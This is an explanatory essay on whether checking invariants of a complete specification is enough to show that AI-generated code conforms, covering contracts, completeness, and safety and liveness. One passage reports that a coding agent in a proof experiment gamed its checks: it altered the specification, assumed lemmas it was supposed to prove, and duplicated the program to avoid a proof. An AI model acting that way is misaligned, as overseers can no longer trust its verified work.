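# Checking invariants as a conformance test for generated code, when the specification is complete

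## The claim and the argument behind it

Conformance testing checks a program against its specification, a statement of how the program ought to behave. Programmers have long done this by running tests, writing mathematical proofs and reading one another's code. Large language models now write code faster than people can read it, and many engineers want a mechanical check to replace the human reader. One proposal is to write a complete specification and then check only that the generated code keeps the specification's invariants, the conditions that must hold at all times. The *sufficiency claim* is that once the specification is complete, checking the invariants establishes that the code conforms to it.

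Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on the meanings of "complete" and "invariant", which people who work on generated code use loosely.

### Specifications, states and contracts

For example, a bank program has two accounts, the first holding 70 and the second 30, and receives a request to transfer 20 from the first to the second. The bank's engineers have written two invariants, "the total stays 100" and "no balance is negative".

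A *state* is everything the program stores at one moment, here the pair of balances (70, 30). A *trace* is the sequence of states, or of events, in one run. If the program debits one account and then credits the other, the trace of a successful transfer is (70, 30), (50, 30), (50, 50).

A *specification* states which behaviours of a program are acceptable. It may be written in English or as formulas. A *complete* specification rejects every behaviour that its author would reject, and an *exact* specification also allows every acceptable behaviour. A property is *too weak* if it allows unacceptable behaviour and *too strong* if it rejects acceptable behaviour. (Research papers often use "sound" and "complete" for these ideas, but in opposite senses, which is a reason to avoid the pair.) Code *conforms* to a specification when the specification allows everything the code can do.

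For a single operation, the usual formal specification is a *contract*. It consists of a *precondition*, which must hold before the call, and a *postcondition*, which is what the call then guarantees about its result in relation to its input. Computer scientists write the two on either side of the code C, in a notation named after Tony Hoare:

{P} C {Q}

Read aloud, this Hoare triple is "if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards". For the transfer it becomes {a = 70 and b = 30} transfer(20) {a = 50 and b = 50}. A contract that covers every amount needs names for the old balances, say x and y:

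{a = x and b = y and 0 ≤ n ≤ x} transfer(n) {a = x − n and b = y + n}

If two accounts hold x and y, and the amount n is no more than x, then after the transfer the first holds x − n and the second holds y + n. The postcondition compares the balances before and after the transfer.

A *state invariant* is a condition on a single state that must hold in every state the program can reach between operations. Halfway through the transfer, the balances are 50 and 30 and the total is 80, but this is not a breach because the operation is still under way. *Specification and Verification*, an account of Microsoft's research language Spec#, gives a similar example of a stereo object whose invariant relates its two speakers. A method that turns up the volume changes the object in two steps, and the invariant may be false after the first step until the second restores it. Spec# makes the programmer mark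 the stretch of code in which the invariant may lapse.

### Loop invariants

Much of the research on language models and "invariants" is about something else. A *loop invariant* is a condition that holds at each pass of a loop, and its job is to serve as a step in a proof. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, set out the standard rule. To prove {P} while B do C {Q}, one looks for a condition I that meets three demands:

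- P implies I (the condition is true when the loop begins);
- {I and B} C {I} (each pass keeps it true);
- I and not-B together imply Q (when the loop stops, the condition delivers the postcondition).

In one of their examples, the goal is to prove that a variable x does not end up equal to 700. The condition "x is greater than 0" holds throughout but does not help, since 700 is also greater than 0. The condition "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" also holds throughout, and it proves the goal because 700 leaves a remainder of 0.

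If a programmer replaces a loop with another calculation, the loop invariant disappears and the user loses nothing, but a requirement such as "no balance is negative" must still hold after every rewrite. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, the best of nine models, supplied 710 correct loop invariants on a benchmark of 866 programs. That figure measures how well the model helps prove assertions that someone else had already written, not whether those assertions captured what anyone wanted.

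State invariants share a name with loop invariants because the two have nearly the same form. *Loop invariants* (2012) makes this point about class invariants, which are state invariants for one kind of object. Every object satisfies its class invariant on creation, and every operation open to outside callers preserves it, so the object's life resembles a loop with one operation per pass. The proofs are therefore similar, and only the purposes differ. From here on, "invariant" alone means a state invariant.

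### Oracles, property-based tests and proof tools

Every check needs an *oracle*, which decides whether an observed result is right. In an ordinary unit test, the oracle is an expected answer that somebody typed in. For example, transferring 20 from the first account to the second, starting from (70, 30), should give (50, 50). A second program can also be the oracle. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how engineers at the monitoring company Datadog had a coding agent write its own version of Redis, a widely used in-memory database. The engineers ran a simple lookup table beside it and compared the two after every operation.

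A *property-based test* checks a general property on many generated inputs. Topos Institute (2026) defines a property as an ordinary function from test inputs to true or false, and the aim of testing as finding an input that makes it false. *Does your code match your spec?*, from the makers of Kiro, an Amazon coding environment, works through a traffic-light simulator with the invariant that at most one direction ever has a green light. A testing library generates 100 random sequences of operations, and the test checks the invariant on the state after each step of each sequence. If a sequence fails, the library reduces it to a small one that still fails, so that a person or an agent can see the cause.

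A proof tool does not rely on sampling. The Spec# verifier translates a method and its contract into one logical formula, which is valid exactly when no run of the method can break the contract, and passes the formula to an automatic theorem prover. Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, work in much the same way. Lean is a different kind of tool, a proof assistant, in which a person or a model writes the proof and a small trusted program checks each step. In all of these, *verifier acceptance* is the tool's report that the code meets the specification someone wrote for it.

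### Specification-driven development

These ideas are decades old, but they have become urgent because of *specification-driven development*, in which a team now treats the specification rather than the code as the authoritative text. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried three tools described this way and found that the label covers different practices. Some teams write a specification before the code and then throw it away. Others keep both and update them together. In the most radical version, "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification and a model regenerates the code. One of the tools, Tessl, can mark its generated files "do not edit".

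Car manufacturers already do something like this. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes engineers who build a control algorithm in the modelling tool Simulink and generate C code from it that nobody edits by hand. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to existing software. Its system describes a codebase in layered natural language, rebuilds the source from that description alone to show that the two are equivalent, and then handles maintenance requests through the description. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the American insurer GEICO, gives the specification precedence when it conflicts with the code, so the team corrects or regenerates the code.

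Language models generate code inconsistently, though. Böckeler got different code from the same specification on repeated runs, even when the specification covered only a single file. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) adds that the differences can be functional, and that gaps in a specification resurface in unpredictable forms each time the model regenerates the code. Carefully reviewing one version of the code therefore gives little assurance about the next.

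The volume of generated code makes review harder. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain, whose company Aviator sells tools to teams that code with AI, cites data on more than 10,000 developers showing that teams that use AI heavily merge 98% more changes and that their review time rises by 91%. He wants people to review the contract instead of the code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) likewise proposes reviewing the specification rather than the code, and treats the generated files as build products that a team need not store. It is less clear that a specification helps people who still review the code. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports that having one did not make reviewers better at finding bugs, although they were more confident and took longer.

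If nobody reads the code, something else has to accept or reject it, and several practitioners propose a list of invariants. In *Invariant Tests*, brennhill wants tests that block any change that breaks an invariant. His example is a payment system that must end up with exactly one database record of a payment, however many times the provider sends the same notification. Sand (2025), in *Beyond tests*, recommends asserting "what must always be true" before any testing begins. Keles and colleagues report the most ambitious case, a message-streaming service called Helix. They settled the core invariants before the agents wrote any code. One was that readers can retrieve every message the system has acknowledged. They then ran millions of simulated executions with artificial disk and network faults, and people read the results instead of the code. They write that explicit invariants turn each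 new version into "an objective pass/fail decision".

The Helix report is a company's account of its own system, which at the time ran in a staging environment. Besides invariants, the checks included round-trip tests (compress a file, decompress it, compare) and comparisons between implementations, so the result does not show what invariants alone would have achieved. Other proposals also combine invariants with other checks. Jain treats invariants as one guardrail among several, and *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) would accept only code that also satisfies contracts and acceptance tests. Most of these writers defend a weaker claim than that invariants are sufficient on their own.

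Sand and brennhill also use the word "invariant" broadly. One of Sand's examples, that "Submit for Approval" must come after "Draft Saved", is a condition on the order of events in a trace. brennhill tells developers to ask what must be true once an operation completes, and the answer is often a postcondition.

### The four premises

Written out as an argument, the sufficiency claim looks like this:

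1. The specification is complete.
2. The invariants checked entail the specification: any behaviour that keeps them all is a behaviour the specification allows.
3. The check covers every execution.
4. The code and assumptions checked are those that run.

Therefore code that passes behaves as intended.

The argument is valid, and a little notation shows why. Let R be the set of behaviours that the running code can produce, K the set of behaviours that keep the invariants, S the set that the specification allows, and W the set that the user would accept. The sign ⊆ means "lies wholly inside". Premises 3 and 4 together turn a passed check into R ⊆ K. Premise 2 is K ⊆ S, and premise 1 is S ⊆ W. Put end to end, they give

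R ⊆ K ⊆ S ⊆ W

and so everything the code can do is something the user would accept. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to attack a premise.

Premise 3 separates tests from proofs. A hundred random sequences of traffic-light operations are a sample, and Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* calls the result evidence, not proof. A verifier covers every input, but only under its assumptions, which are the subject of premise 4. A Spec# programmer can insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof, and the verifier doesn't check for some failures, such as running out of stack memory. Datadog has tried to secure both premises by design in a later system, Temper, described in Anthropic's customer story *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* (2026). The agent writes a specification and no application code. A fixed program explores every state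 reachable under the specification, checks the invariants there, and then executes that same specification, so there is no separate code that could diverge from it.

Premise 1 is contested for a different reason, since some critics hold that a specification detailed enough to be complete is already a program.

The short form of the claim, "complete the specification, then check the invariants", includes premise 1 but relies on premise 2 without stating it. This is easy to miss because engineers usually derive their invariants from the specification, and a careful derivation does guarantee that every behaviour the specification allows will keep the invariants (S ⊆ K). The argument needs the converse, K ⊆ S. Even if every invariant on a list follows from the specification and matters a great deal, the list as a whole can still admit behaviour that the specification forbids. Cook makes this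 point in *Automation and Validation*, where he calls consistency checks on AI output, such as checking that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, necessary but not sufficient.

Practitioners recognise this danger. Keles and colleagues concede that "incomplete invariants" can produce automated confidence in wrong behaviour, and Kiro warns that a property that is too weak will pass even when the behaviour is wrong. But "incomplete" covers two separate faults. If a requirement is missing from the specification, premise 1 is false and someone has to ask the user for it. If the requirement is in the specification but no invariant enforces it, premise 2 is false and asking the user again will not help.

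Premise 2 would be true by definition if everything in the specification counted as an invariant, including postconditions and rules about the order of events. The sufficiency claim would then hold, but it would only mean that the code should be checked against the whole specification. Checking invariants saves work only if the list of them is shorter or simpler than the specification, as "the total stays 100" and "no balance is negative" are simpler than the contract for a transfer. Someone would then have to show that the list entails the rest of the specification, but a program can satisfy every invariant on a list like that and still fail the task.

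## What makes a specification complete

Premise 1 requires a complete specification, meaning one that rules out every behaviour its author would reject. Because completeness depends on what the author wants, the same document can be complete for one person and incomplete for another.

In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne, a consultant in formal specification, says that a specification corresponds to the set of all programs that would satisfy it. Each new requirement shrinks the set. Wayne calls the specification "sufficient" once its author would be happy with any program left in the set. His example is a business person who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. That request allows a command-line script or a phone app, and a conversion factor of 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. The one-line request is sufficient if the person would accept any of these,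 but not if they wanted a text box on a website.

Wayne adds in a footnote that only good-faith programs count, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. Colleagues can rely on each other's good faith, but a mechanical check doesn't test for it, so the sufficiency claim holds only if the specification itself rules out the mining.

An earlier issue of his newsletter, *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), shows how easily a wrong program can satisfy a specification. The test "the maximum of [1, 3, 2] is 3" is a small specification. A function that returns the largest absolute value passes it, but returns 5 for [−5, 2], where the maximum is 2.

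### Four properties that resemble completeness

A specification is *consistent* if at least one program can satisfy it. Suppose the bank's engineers require that every requested transfer goes through and that no balance is ever negative. No program can meet both requirements when someone asks to move 50 out of an account holding 20. This specification is still complete, because it allows no programs at all and therefore no bad ones. Engineers who add requirements to make a specification complete also have to check that the requirements don't contradict each other.

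A specification is *exact* if it is complete and no acceptable program fails it. MIT's course notes *Designing Specifications* (2015) compare several specifications for a function that finds a value in an array. One allows any position where the value occurs, and another requires the lowest. If the person writing the specification doesn't care which position the function returns, the stricter version is complete but not exact, because it rejects an acceptable search that starts from the end. The sufficiency claim still holds, because every program that passes is acceptable.

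A specification is *deterministic* if it fixes a single outcome for every permitted input. A complete specification doesn't have to be deterministic. For example, a build tool has to put tasks in an order that respects their dependencies (a topological order). If "compile" and "write the manual" must both come before "package", either can go first, and a complete specification may allow both orders. A deterministic specification can also be incomplete. One of the MIT examples requires the value to occur exactly once in the array. This fixes the answer for every permitted array but allows any behavior when the value is missing, so the specification is incomplete if its author wants −1 in that case.

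*Sufficient completeness* comes from research on data types in the 1970s. Guttag, Horowitz and Musser (1976), in *The Design of Data Type Specifications*, describe a stack, a pile of items in which the last one added is the first one removed, by equations. NEWSTACK is the empty stack, PUSH adds an item, POP removes the top item and TOP reads it:

- POP(NEWSTACK) = NEWSTACK
- POP(PUSH(s, i)) = s
- TOP(NEWSTACK) = UNDEFINED
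- TOP(PUSH(s, i)) = i

(Two further equations define a test for emptiness.) No equation covers TOP(POP(s)), and none has to, because the POP equations reduce every stack to one built from NEWSTACK and PUSH alone. If a program pushes a, pushes b and then pops, the top item is

TOP(POP(PUSH(PUSH(NEWSTACK, a), b))) = TOP(PUSH(NEWSTACK, a)) = a

This calculation would stop halfway without the last equation on the list. Guttag and Horning, in *The algebraic specification of abstract data types* (1978), call a set of equations sufficiently complete when the answer to every such question about a value follows from them.

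Sufficient completeness depends only on the equations, not on what the user wants, and later researchers developed methods for verifying it. For example, the first equation makes popping an empty stack do nothing. A user who wanted an error message would reject every program that obeyed this equation, even though the equations are sufficiently complete.

### Sorting, specified three times

Suppose a school has an alphabetical list of pupils with their year groups (Ann 2, Bob 1, Cal 2) and wants it sorted by year. A Northeastern University lecture begins with a very weak specification for sorting, "a list of integers goes in and a list of integers comes out". A function that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it. The natural improvement is to require that *the output is ordered*.

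A specification for sorting that requires only that the output be in order is too weak. *Another classic mis-specification*, from the University of Washington, gives a loop that meets this specification by ignoring the data and writing 1, 2, 3 and so on into the array. A function that always returns an empty list also meets it. The mistake is easy to make in practice. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) recommends property-based tests and illustrates them with a sorting test that checks only the order. The empty-list function would pass that test on any number of random inputs, although the two example-based tests printed above it in the paper would catch the fault.

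The next version adds that *the output has the same elements with the same multiplicity*, meaning the same number of copies of each. University of Texas at Austin's *specifications for a sorting program* informally explains a permutation as a list that contains the same elements, and leaves the precise definition for later. If "contains" only means membership, then [1, 2] is an acceptable sorted version of [2, 1, 2]. Counting the copies rules this out. For plain integers, the specification then allows no wrong output, because two sorted lists with the same numbers in the same quantities are the same list.

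Records are different because two of them can have equal keys without being the same record. The list Bob 1, Cal 2, Ann 2 is in order by year and has the right pupils, but a school that expects each year to stay alphabetical would reject it.

The final version adds that *equal records keep their original order*, which programmers call stability. Write a for the input list and b for the output. There must be a rearrangement π of the positions such that b[i] = a[π(i)] and, whenever i < j,

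key(b[i]) < key(b[j]), or key(b[i]) = key(b[j]) and π(i) < π(j).

This effectively sorts pairs made of a key and an original position. No two records start in the same position, so all the pairs differ, and only one arrangement puts them in increasing order. The only output left is Bob 1, Ann 2, Cal 2, and any program that returns a wrong list fails the specification. If the school had not cared about ties, the second version would have been exact, and requiring stability would have made the specification too strong.

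### What counts as observable

A program can return the right list and still be unacceptable because it takes an hour, exhausts the computer's memory or copies the pupils' names into a public log. The sorting specification only relates the output list to the input list, so it doesn't rule out any of these.

If a behaviour is a pair (input, output), a specification S may lie wholly inside W, the set of behaviours the user accepts. If the user then begins to care about speed, a behaviour becomes a triple (input, output, time), and W keeps only the triples with, say, a time under one second. S places no limit on time, so it no longer lies inside W, even though its text is unchanged. Completeness is therefore always relative to a list of things that someone can observe. Bernot and Bidoit (1992) made this explicit for algebraic specifications, with a definition of correctness that depends on which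 operations allow observations.

Failure is the easiest observable to forget. A Hoare triple requires its postcondition to hold only if the code finishes, so a sorting routine that runs forever satisfies all three versions above when they are used as postconditions. Wayne points out a similar gap in his own formula for the maximum of a set, which requires the returned value to belong to the set and to be at least as large as every member. An empty set has no members, so a program can comply only by returning no value, and the formula doesn't specify whether it should report an error, crash or hang.

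Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, counts running time as a functional requirement. He says that engineers, who often call it "non-functional" and leave it out of the specification, do so only because it is hard to formalise. One of his examples is that a lift's doors should begin to open within half a second of a passenger pressing the button.

Leaked information is harder to see than slowness. A password check that compares characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch gives the right answer on every input, but an attacker can work out the password one character at a time by timing the replies. To rule this out, the specification has to require that the running time not depend on the secret, which is a condition on how several runs compare.

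Specification writers can add any of these demands once they think of them. A claim that a specification is complete can be examined only if it lists the observables it covers, as in "complete with respect to results and termination."

### The world and the machine

Most users want something further away than a program's output. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, built a theory of requirements around that distance. They use *requirement* for a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. They use "specification" more narrowly than usual, for the behaviour demanded of the machine at the point where it meets the world. Jackson writes the link between them as

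E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S together.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works this through for a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the controlling computer can't detect anyone entering. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The designers therefore need to know that a visitor enters only after pushing, that the next visitor can't push until the first has entered, and that nobody can push a locked barrier. Given those facts, a rule about when to lock the barrier can ensure that the requirement is met. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, the software has still met its specification, but the visitor has entered without paying.

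Jackson's lift example illustrates the same problem with numbers. A sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor switches on leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear increased the stopping distance to 12 inches, the same software would leave the car 3.75 inches above the floor but still conform to its specification.

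Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements work is complete. That is true of what people have written down, because someone can try to prove that R follows from E and S. Such a proof doesn't show that R is what the customer wanted. Jackson and Zave ask, for example, whether the turnstile's requirement is really about admitting visitors or about the zoo's profits. Jackson also warns that any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions.

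No tool can certify that a specification is complete with respect to a requirement nobody has stated. In Jackson and Zave's turnstile example, a zoo lets a teacher insert thirty coins and then bring in the class. Suppose the owner of another zoo wants each visitor to pay immediately before entering, but never wrote this down. Both owners would submit identical files to a completeness checker, so it would have to return the same verdict for both, and "complete" would be right for the first zoo and wrong for the second. A tool can still find a case that the text leaves open and show it to the owners, who then have to decide.

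### Whether a complete specification is already code

Some programmers accept that a specification could be complete but think that writing one would save no work. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Gonzalez, 2026) argues that a document precise enough to generate a working program must become code or something very like it. Its main example is Symphony, a program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published Symphony with a specification and suggested that users have their own agent build it. The specification lists database fields, gives the formula for the delay before each retry, and includes a start-up routine in pseudocode.

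Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from this document. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a request to create an empty git repository. Gonzalez thinks lengthening the document would hardly help, because it is already one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation.

One failed attempt isn't enough to tell whether the document left something out or the agent failed to follow it. And a text one-sixth the length of a program saves a lot of writing, if it is enough. Gonzalez also cites YAML, a common format for configuration files. It has a very detailed specification and a conformance test suite, yet he says most implementations still don't conform fully. But people can use those tests to find the deviations. YAML shows that code can depart from a detailed specification, which is a different problem from a specification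 becoming code itself.

The most direct reply draws on Wayne's sets of programs. A specification that allows more than one program is not itself the program. *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (Fowler, 2026) applies this to a web service whose visible behaviour is fully specified, including its error conditions and response times. One team could build the service in Rust and another in Go, using different databases and sharing almost no source code. This holds even if part of the specification is executable. For example, the line `decode(encode(x)) == x` can be run and constrains every encoder, but it does not implement an encoder.

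Leaving choices open has a drawback, however. LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) notes that when each user's agent builds a different Symphony, no one has a standard version to debug or secure.

A specification can also be much shorter than an efficient program. The MIT notes distinguish operational specifications, which list the steps, from declarative ones, which describe only the outcome and are usually shorter. Symphony's pseudocode is operational. Stable sorting has a declarative specification one sentence long. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the list until one fits, but 20 records have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, so much of a real sorting program is there to make it fast. Wayne makes a similar comparison in *What if the spec doesn't match the code?*, where a few lines of a modelling language describe a reader taking a value from a queue and adding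 it to a total. The real program also needs storage, a client library and logging.

This reply works well for sorting but badly for something like a payroll system with hundreds of local exceptions. Those exceptions are most of what the author wants, and the specification has to list them all. Livshits, who favours formal checks, agrees that a full formal specification of a chaotic real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Pavel Panchekha, who specifies web page layouts in logic, calls a single end-to-end specification an unusual special case.

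Even a specification as long as the code is useful, because it gives people a second description to check the code against. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Livshits describes several ways to compare them, from property-based tests on thousands of inputs to types that stop faulty code from compiling. The specification can also help its author find what it leaves open. Hayes and Jones (1989) argued against making specifications executable, since this restricts what people can express and can harm the implementation. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, defended the practice partly because users can watch an executable specification run and tell its author what is wrong.

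Gonzalez's claim about identity is therefore wrong, but the claim about labour holds for many kinds of software. Fowler partly agrees with the second claim, conceding that people gain nothing if they have to restate every implementation decision in another form. He expects agents to do the clerical work of keeping the specification and code consistent, while people decide which facts matter.

Fowler also gives up premise 1 for large systems, because he thinks every specification of a complex system is incomplete until people have run the system, and probably afterwards. In one of his examples, a database query contains an odd hint that somebody added three years ago to fix a slowdown. An agent that regenerates the service removes the hint, and response times rise sharply. The specification set no limit on response time under real loads, and only the old code contained the fix. Brooker (2025),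 an engineer at Amazon Web Services, likewise describes specifications as loops of conversation and correction. Breunig (2026), in *the spec driven development triangle*, reached a similar view after publishing a software library that contained a specification but no code. If they are right, the author of a large system can claim at most that its specification is complete for everything learned so far.

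### A trial of writing only specifications

In September 2026 the software consultancy Tweag published a direct trial of the idea, *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026). Spiwack set out to write only specifications and a very small amount of code, mostly types, while a language model wrote the rest of the code and all the proofs. He chose a small SAT solver as the program and worked in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true-or-false values of its variables that make the formula true.

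Much of it went well. The model was good at writing proofs, and when a proof needed a missing lemma, it added the lemma in another file, which older automation doesn't do. It also repaired proofs after the program changed. When it concluded that a statement was unprovable, it produced counterexamples that helped Spiwack see his mistake. He found the whole process considerably faster than writing a program and its proofs by hand.

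Spiwack thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program alone. A SAT solver has a simple specification: any values it returns must make the formula true, and it may answer "impossible" only if no values would. But the proof also needed an internal invariant about 50 lines long, which, like a loop invariant, was only a step in the proof. Spiwack got it wrong and forgot parts of it, and each correction meant another long wait for the agent. One proof file grew past 7,000 lines, and he no longer understood what was in it. He estimates that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code, and he usually used up a week's allowance of model time in under two days.

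The specification also left out the algorithm. A solver that tries every combination of values meets the specification above, but 50 variables have about a quadrillion combinations. Spiwack reports that the agent wrote slow code and would change a function's algorithm if that made a proof easier, so he still had to read the code carefully. Specifying running time as well could catch some of this automatically, but the specification would be longer and the proofs harder.

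The agent sometimes altered the specification or assumed a lemma it was supposed to prove, and once it duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. Spiwack advises keeping the important statements visually separate from the proofs, so that a person notices when one of them changes. He calls this a single small experiment, and he expects formal methods to become practical in more places as proofs take less effort. But he was not persuaded that people should program by writing specifications and leaving nearly all the code to a model.

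## What invariants can and cannot express

For the bank, premise 2 means that any program that keeps the total at 100 and never lets a balance go negative also carries out transfers as the contract requires. The example is small enough to count everything these two invariants allow.

### Counting the outcomes

If an invariant requires two whole-number balances to be non-negative and add up to 100, 101 pairs satisfy it, from (0, 100) to (100, 0). When the balances are (70, 30) and a customer asks to move 20 from the first to the second, the correct result is (50, 50), but a program that ends with any of the other 100 pairs also passes the check.

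Ordinary bugs produce some of those 100 outcomes. A program that ignores the request leaves (70, 30), and one that moves the money the wrong way leaves (90, 10). The invariants do catch a program that credits the second account without debiting the first, because (70, 50) adds up to 120. Only experiments can show how many real bugs break an invariant like this. Adding a third account while keeping the total at 100 raises the number of possible outcomes to 5,151, of which only one is right.

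Adding more invariants doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the engineers add "the first account holds 50". The correct program starts at (70, 30), so it would break this rule before doing anything. An invariant that the correct program keeps must be true at (70, 30), where the program starts, and a program that stays there forever keeps it too. In Hoare's notation,

{I} skip {I}

is true for every condition I, where "skip" is the command that does nothing. So no list of state invariants, however long, can exclude the idle program without also excluding the correct one. Much the same goes for the program that moves money the wrong way. If (90, 10) is a pair of balances the bank could properly hold on some other day, every invariant has to allow it.

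### Comparing before and after

The contract excludes the idle program because its postcondition relates the new balances to the old ones. After a transfer of 20 from (70, 30), only (50, 50) satisfies the postcondition. Programming languages with contracts need a way to refer to the earlier state. In *Specification and Verification*, the postcondition of the method that turns up the stereo uses `old(Volume())` for the volume before the call and requires the new volume to exceed it by the requested amount.

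The contract also implies both invariants. If the old balances are x and y, the total is unchanged because (x − n) + (y + n) = x + y. The first balance cannot become negative because the precondition requires n to be no more than a, and the second only grows. If engineers have verified every operation against a contract like this, and the starting balances satisfy the invariants, checking the invariants tells them nothing new.

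Invariants are still useful where no contract applies. If a customer asks to move 80 out of an account holding 70, the precondition is false, so the contract allows any result, but the invariants forbid a balance of −10. They also cover operations that have no contract, such as a monthly database cleanup script.

### Remembering the past

Suppose the bank carries out transfer request number 17, but its reply gets lost and the customer's phone sends the request again. The bank should move the money only once. A faulty program moves it twice, producing the trace (70, 30), (50, 50), (30, 70). All three states satisfy both invariants, and both steps satisfy the postcondition for a transfer of 20. Detecting the error requires knowing that the two requests had the same number.

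One remedy is to add memory to the state. A *history variable* records what has happened so far and has no effect on what the program does next. Let h be the list of requests that the bank has confirmed, each with its number and amount, and assume for simplicity that they all go from the first account to the second. Let D(h) be the sum of the amounts in h, counting each request number only once. The rule about repeated requests is then a condition on a single state:

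a = 70 − D(h) and b = 30 + D(h)

At the start h is empty, D(h) is 0 and the balances are (70, 30). After the first confirmation D(h) is 20, so the balances should be (50, 50). After the repeat, h has two entries with the number 17, but D(h) is still 20, so the balances should stay the same. A program that moves the money again now has (30, 70), which breaks the invariant. The invariant also catches a program that confirms request 17 without moving any money, and one that moves it the wrong way.

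This technique works for every *safety property*, which informally means a rule that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property P is a set of executions. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ. Then P is a safety property if

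whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that no continuation β puts σᵢβ in P.

Every execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Alpern and Schneider's examples include a rule that a server handles requests in the order they arrive. A postcondition is also a safety property, violated when the program finishes with the wrong result.

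Any safety property P can be expressed as a state invariant if the state includes a variable h that records the whole trace so far. The invariant is that *h can still continue into an execution in P*. If an execution is in P, the invariant holds in every state, because the rest of the execution is such a continuation. If an execution is not in P, then by the definition of safety some finite prefix of it has no continuation in P, and the invariant is false when h equals that prefix. Abadi and Lamport use almost the same construction in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* to prove that a state machine can generate any safety property. Each state of their machine contains the list of all the visible states so far.

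Abadi and Lamport also give conditions under which adding a history variable doesn't change the program's visible behaviour. Every step of the enlarged program must match a step of the original, and every step the original could take must remain possible. If the generated code writes h itself, it could record the repeated request as number 18, and (30, 70) would then pass. The test harness should therefore record requests and replies from outside the program.

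### Requirements that no finite run can break

A program that accepts every request but never confirms one or moves any money keeps h empty and the balances at (70, 30), so it satisfies even the history invariant. But it breaks the rule that *every accepted request is eventually carried out*.

However long a customer has waited, the bank might still carry out the transfer at the next step, so no finite run can violate this rule. Alpern and Schneider make this the definition of a *liveness property*. P is a liveness property if

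for every finite sequence of states α, there is a continuation β that puts αβ in P.

The recipe for turning a property into an invariant fails for liveness properties, because every h can still continue into an execution in P, so the invariant rejects no program. Proving liveness takes a different kind of argument, based on a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, such as the number of requests ahead of the customer's in the bank's queue. If that number never rises and the bank always eventually lowers it, the customer's turn must come.

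Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the bank carries out every accepted request exactly once" requires that the bank never carry out a request more than once (safety) and that it eventually carry out each accepted request at least once (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

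Given any property P, let M be the set of executions all of whose finite beginnings can still continue into P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of everything in P together with everything outside M. An execution in both M and L must be in P, so

P = M ∩ L

It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If a finite sequence α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every continuation of α lies outside M and is therefore in L.

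Splitting a property into safety and liveness is useful because the two parts need different proofs. An invariant with access to the full history can enforce the safety part, M, exactly, but it can't enforce the liveness part, L. Being able to split a property in two isn't remarkable on its own, since Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties if programs have at least two possible states.

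Engineers often get around this by setting a deadline. "The bank carries out every accepted request within five seconds" is a safety property if the state includes a clock, because the rule is broken as soon as the fifth second ends without a transfer. Any program that keeps this invariant also satisfies the original rule, so premise 2 is true again. However, the invariant is stricter than the original rule, since it rejects a program that takes six seconds. Most customers would prefer the deadline anyway. A deadline is harder to choose for a transfer that has to wait until another bank's computers are back online.

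### Requirements that compare runs

Another reasonable requirement is that *the reply to a customer reveals nothing about other customers' balances*. Suppose a bank has three accounts and a known total of 300. (With only two accounts, each customer could work out the other's balance by subtraction.) The first customer has 70 and sends 20 to the second. In one run the other two accounts hold 30 and 200, and in another they hold 130 and 100. If the program replies "OK" in one run and "Thank you" in the other, the customer learns something about the other accounts.

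A program that always replies "OK" reveals nothing about other people's balances, and neither does one that always replies "Thank you". Any set of permitted executions that accepts both programs must contain both of the runs above, so it can't exclude a program that switches between the replies according to those balances. Adding a history variable doesn't help, because it records the past of only one run.

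Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express such requirements as sets of sets of traces, which they call *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a program satisfies it if every one of the program's traces is in the set. A program satisfies a hyperproperty if its entire set of traces is a member of the hyperproperty. Secrecy is a hyperproperty. So is a limit on the average response time over all executions, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

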